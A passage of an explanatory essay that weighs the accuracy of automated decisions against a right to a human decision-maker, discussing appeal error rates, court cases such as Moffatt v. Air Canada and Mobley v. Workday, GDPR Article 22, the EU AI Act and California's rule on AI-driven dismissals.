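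If such a system refused a third applicant, Carla, she would know which referee signed the refusal. But a referee who spent five minutes on a long transcript might be unable to answer her questions without consulting the software. Carla could blame the referee, but the referee may have had little influence on the decision.

### The people whom officials get wrong

Keeping answerable officials can harm applicants. If 10,000 people apply, Anna's official and her equally accurate colleagues will get 800 cases wrong, while Ben's system will get 300 wrong. Keeping the officials gives every applicant someone who can answer for the decision, but it also leads to 500 more wrong decisions. Some of those 500 people will lose money they need, and an official's explanation will not replace it.

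Huq reports that in 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a very effective program for finding dangerous water pipes and went back to human decisions, which located far fewer of them. Tasioulas cites a study of American asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, although the court had assigned cases at random. An applicant refused by the stricter judge can read the judge's reasons, but was probably refused because of the random assignment.

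Huq argues that giving people a right to appeal the system's decisions to an official, an obvious compromise, can increase the number of mistakes, because people whom the system correctly refused will appeal too. Suppose the system refuses 10,000 applicants, 300 of them wrongly, and 200 of those 300 appeal, along with 1,000 of the 9,700 it refused correctly. The table shows what happens if officials are equally accurate with both groups.

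| Appeals decided correctly | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals overturned | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180 | 100 | 80 fewer |
| 85% | 170 | 150 | 20 fewer |
| 80% | 160 | 200 | 40 more |

An official who is right four times out of five would make the total worse. Huq also expects that wealth and education will affect who appeals, so some of the people with the strongest cases may never reach the official. He cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk score made its predictions less accurate. His other example is weaker because it shows more inconsistency but not more errors. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences almost doubled in some places.

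The table also counts every error equally. Paying a benefit to someone who narrowly fails to qualify costs the public money, and Huq is right that a needier person might have received that money. But wrongly refusing someone with no other income may leave her homeless. If a wrong refusal does three times as much harm as a wrong payment, the appeals would be worth having even in the last row, where they correct 160 wrong refusals and create 200 wrong payments.

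Huq considers several grounds for a right to a human decision, including accuracy, the applicant's wish to take part, the state's duty to give reasons and the effects on society, and finds none sufficient. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would let people insist that a system have sound training data and meet proper standards. If Taylor's background check was defective, Huq would fix it for everyone before adding an official to correct individual results. *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises his position more broadly as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

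One reply from supporters of human decisions is that the way someone reaches a decision can matter as well as the result. Tasioulas points out that people want to choose their own spouses even if a government analyst would choose better. But a person who chooses her own spouse is making a decision about her own life, while Anna has no such control because an official decides for her. Her case is more like having one stranger rather than another choose her husband.

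Solove and Matsumi object that accuracy leaves out moral considerations. This objection is weak when a rule bases eligibility on two payslips and a date of birth, but much stronger when an official must decide whether a parent is fit to keep a child. Huq largely agrees. He defends machine decisions only where an agency handles many similar cases and has good data on them, and he says machines should not decide questions with a moral element. He and Tasioulas therefore disagree less than it seems, though they would still disagree about Ben.

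Another reply is to divide the work differently. An agency could let software approve claims but require an official to make every refusal, since someone who gets the money has little need for an explanation. Or it could tell applicants both error rates and let them choose. Someone like Dhami's offenders could choose an official, with an error rate of 8%, and someone who mainly wanted the right result could choose the system, with an error rate of 3%. Both arrangements would still have some of the problems in the table, because officials would sometimes pay people who did not qualify. But applicants who chose an official would at least have accepted the greater risk of a wrong refusal themselves.

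Even some people who care about more than accuracy have lost confidence in the right to a human decision. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) examines the right's possible purposes, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it has failed at all of them. He wants the law to protect people's *agency*, their ability to act and influence what happens to them, and thinks that requiring a human in the loop can no longer do this alone. The right could still spread. Shany (2023) finds that supporters of new human rights have justified them with moral claims, an analysis of the problem and evidence of broad political support. A right to a human decision might win that support even if Huq is correct that it lacks a sound moral basis.

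### Who is liable when a chatbot is wrong

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy, set out on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, did not allow applications after travel.

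In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers (2024) called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

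Under the ruling, a company cannot avoid responsibility by treating its software as a separate party. But the ruling does not entitle customers to an answer from a human. Moffatt won because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and would have had no case if the chatbot had stated the policy correctly. In the example of the two refusals, the ruling would help Ben only if the system had misled him.

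Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens job applicants for many employers, alleging that the software had discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the claim proceed, accepting that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. She did not decide whether the software had discriminated. The ruling matters because an employer and its supplier might otherwise each blame the other.

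In May 2025, however, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. Liability in both disputes depended on whether the result was wrongful and what part the company played in it. Neither claimant asked the court to recognise a right to have a person decide.

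### When the law requires a person

European law comes closer to recognising that right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

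The right in Article 22 does not depend on how often the system errs, so it rests mainly on a claim to a human decision. Ben could invoke it against a system more accurate than any official, unless a law had authorised the agency to use it. But a company may be able to avoid the article by adding a person to the process. Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes that the law gives no guidance on how to judge the quality of the human review. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend.

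American courts have taken a few steps in the same direction. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a computer-generated risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. Huq reads this as requiring a human judge. The ruling does not specify how much weight the judge should give the score, so she might follow it in every case while describing it as one factor among several.

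Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is instead based mostly on expected error and harm. Its stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the systems. The article does not entitle an applicant to have a person decide her case. It is uncertain whether overseers would catch the errors, for the same reasons that human review is unreliable elsewhere.

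These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. If Ben's agency were in the EU, the earlier date would apply to its system.

California's rule on dismissals is closer to Article 22. In 2026 the state banned employers from leaving a decision to fire someone to AI alone, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on the subject in October 2025. An employer cannot avoid such a ban by proving that its software dismisses fewer people unfairly than its managers do. In effect, the ban gives workers a claim to a human decision, even if some legislators supported it because they expected the software to make mistakes. The strength of this claim depends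 on what the manager has to do. If she can comply by signing a list the software has prepared, a dismissed worker will be in Carla's position, because the letter will have a manager's name on it but perhaps nobody will be able to explain the decision.
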